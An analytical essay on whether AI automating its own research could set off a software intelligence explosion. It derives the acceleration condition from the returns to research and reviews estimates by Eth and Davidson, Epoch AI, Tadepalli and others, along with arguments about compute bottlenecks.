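The general condition takes only a few lines to derive. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let *C* be all the research done so far. Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times *A* doubles when *C* doubles, so with suitable units

$$A = C^{r}$$

If agents do all the research, new research accumulates at a rate proportional to *A*. Leaving out the constant,

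$$\frac{dC}{dt} = A = C^{r}$$

The growth rate of software is *r* times the growth rate of *C*, which gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,\frac{1}{C}\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C^{\,r-1}$$

When *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as research accumulates. When *r* equals 1, growth is steady, and when *r* is below 1, it slows down. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. In the next table, the first doubling takes a month.

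| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.4 | 30 days | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 days | 19 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Progress is fast even in the top row, where five doublings in about 300 days make the software roughly 30 times better. Eth and Davidson compare this gain, very loosely, with a year of progress in early 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined.

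In the bottom row, the doublings get so short that the formula gives infinite progress in less than three months, so something outside the formula must slow progress. It could be the time needed to train a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of two main obstacles, and expect better algorithms to shorten the runs. Eventually the software would also approach the best that a fixed set of chips can do, though that limit may be far away. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession, whereas the largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10^26. If the estimate is right, matching the brain's efficiency would cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 100.

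### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* from the history of human research, before agents do all the work. When research effort grows steadily, *C* grows at the same rate, so *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median improvement of 28% a year. For effort, they use the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which grows about 7% a year. This gives an *r* of 4, a figure they advise treating with particular caution.

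Their evidence on AI itself points to lower values. For image recognition they use an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's estimates for related kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards because these figures leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and don't fully count new abilities. They think correcting for each omission could raise the estimate by up to a factor of two, and end with a best guess of 1 to 4. These adjustments are judgement calls, and without them the case for an *r* above 1 is much weaker.

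Later estimates haven't settled the matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists a central value of 1.89 for language models, from work by Ho and Whitfill, and 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli's own figure uses the fall in the compute needed to do a fixed task, which is about 2.5-fold a year, and the growth in research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Before rounding, this gives

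$$r = \frac{\ln 2.51}{\ln 2.36} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

All these calculations attribute the whole improvement to researchers, but the compute for their experiments was also growing. Eth and Davidson accept that holding hardware constant might lower *r* significantly.

### Why a narrow tool barely enters the loop

The derivation assumed that software twice as good does twice as much research. More generally, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by ε%. Effort is then proportional to *A* to the power ε, and the same steps give the condition for acceleration as

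$$r \times \varepsilon > 1$$

For a narrow tool, ε is close to zero. A better language model doesn't make AlphaChip better at placing macros, and it improves AlphaEvolve only on problems with an automatic scorer.

In the model of research tasks in Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% times their share of research spending. If a tool accounts for 5% of spending, ε is at most 0.05, and *r* would have to exceed 20 for the loop to accelerate. The share also shrinks as the tool improves, because the budget moves to the tasks that are still slow.

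Jones combines tasks with a formula like the one for labour and compute, and cites evidence from hundreds of scientific and technological fields that the equivalent of *q* is about −1 in the median field. This evidence comes from differences between people on research teams, so it may not apply to machines. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5 because those tasks no longer limit it. Moving the money spent on those tasks to the remaining ones adds another factor of 1.5, which makes progress 2.25 times as fast overall.

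If machines also take over human tasks, leaving people with a share *h* of what they do now, the most that progress can speed up is

$$\frac{1}{\left(\frac{2}{3}h\right)^{2}}$$

Taking over a quarter of human tasks raises the limit on the speedup to only 4 times, but taking over 90% raises it to 225 times. A tenfold speedup requires taking over a little more than half of the tasks. Jones's example of a narrow advance is AlphaFold, which made predicting the shapes of proteins much easier but did little to speed up drug design as a whole. In Jones's model, a laboratory can move its budget freely between people and machines. An AI company that can't get more chips has less room to adjust, so its limits would be lower.

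A general research agent has a much larger ε, because one improvement in the underlying model can help with every step the agent carries out. If agents did all the work and experiments needed no compute, ε would be 1. With the square-root rule and fixed compute, ε is one half, and *r* must exceed 2. The image recognition estimate of 1.4 would then be equivalent to 0.7, the slowest row in the table of doublings.

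If labour is a poor replacement for compute, ε also falls over time. In the example with *q* = −1, it equals 1/(1 + *L*), which is one half at the start and one eleventh after labour has grown tenfold. Even with *r* = 3, acceleration would stop once labour had doubled. Whitfill and Wu conclude that when σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, lasting acceleration is possible only if ideas get easier to find. That would mean human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

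Tadepalli splits the feedback into two parts. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI already performs, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without running any more agents. The returns to research therefore have to be above 1 on both measures. Tadepalli's estimates are the 1.07 above for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress precisely would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

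The capability figure looks less secure than the efficiency one. It relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Using the mix of task lengths in METR's own test suite, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI still couldn't do. But this assumes that only length makes a task hard. Deciding what an open question calls for may not take long, yet the agents in the shadow evaluations did it badly. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the simulations can't show how much a compute shortage would change the outcome.

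### Whether software alone could drive an explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed a possible "software-only singularity" in late November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In this scenario, AI keeps improving itself through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of compute, making perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

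Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that scarce compute will limit how fast AI improves. AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest improvement in algorithms of any kind of software Epoch AI has studied, each about three- to fourfold a year. That would be an odd coincidence if algorithms improved mainly because of researchers' ideas. One study estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If the figure is similar for AI research, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development stops before efficiency has improved tenfold, and the company has to wait for more chips. AI could also speed up chip production, but only by spreading through the whole supply chain.

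Epoch AI also points out that decades of better programming tools have not caused an explosion in research. This argument is somewhat weaker since METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, although a doubling is well below the ceiling of 5 for an elasticity of 0.7. The manufacturing figure is only an analogy, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception.

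Eth and Davidson reply that experiments matter for the information they provide, and that better researchers can get more information from the same chips. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Many agents working together could check each experiment for bugs before it starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and compare the result with every earlier one. They could also do work that needs few large runs, such as fine-tuning or improving the software around a model. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute efficiently on TasteVal, which gives this argument some support, though the tasks were small and had clear scores.

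Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. In the formula, *K* would then grow along with *L*, and if the two grew equally fast, compute would never become a bottleneck.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, adds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that AI research has many measures of success that a program can check, such as pretraining loss. Patel and a Princeton student compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is a good reason to expect that agents can do such work, but it is weaker evidence about compute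 limits, because researchers usually test a filter by training a model on the filtered text.

Much of the disagreement depends on how large an experiment has to be. If small tests remain informative, efficiency gains let researchers run more of them on the same compute, as Eth and Davidson hope. But they concede that if the best systems reach the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, tests on models the size of GPT-3 may not be very useful. If experiments must grow in step with the best models, efficiency gains don't help, because companies use them to build larger models, which then require larger tests.

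Learning from small runs only partly gets around this. Whitfill and Wu note that researchers who can extrapolate from tests a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many, but this is a fixed multiple. It doesn't change whether the loop accelerates unless agents keep getting better at extrapolating. Companies have relied on small test runs for years, so today's pace already includes much of the benefit.
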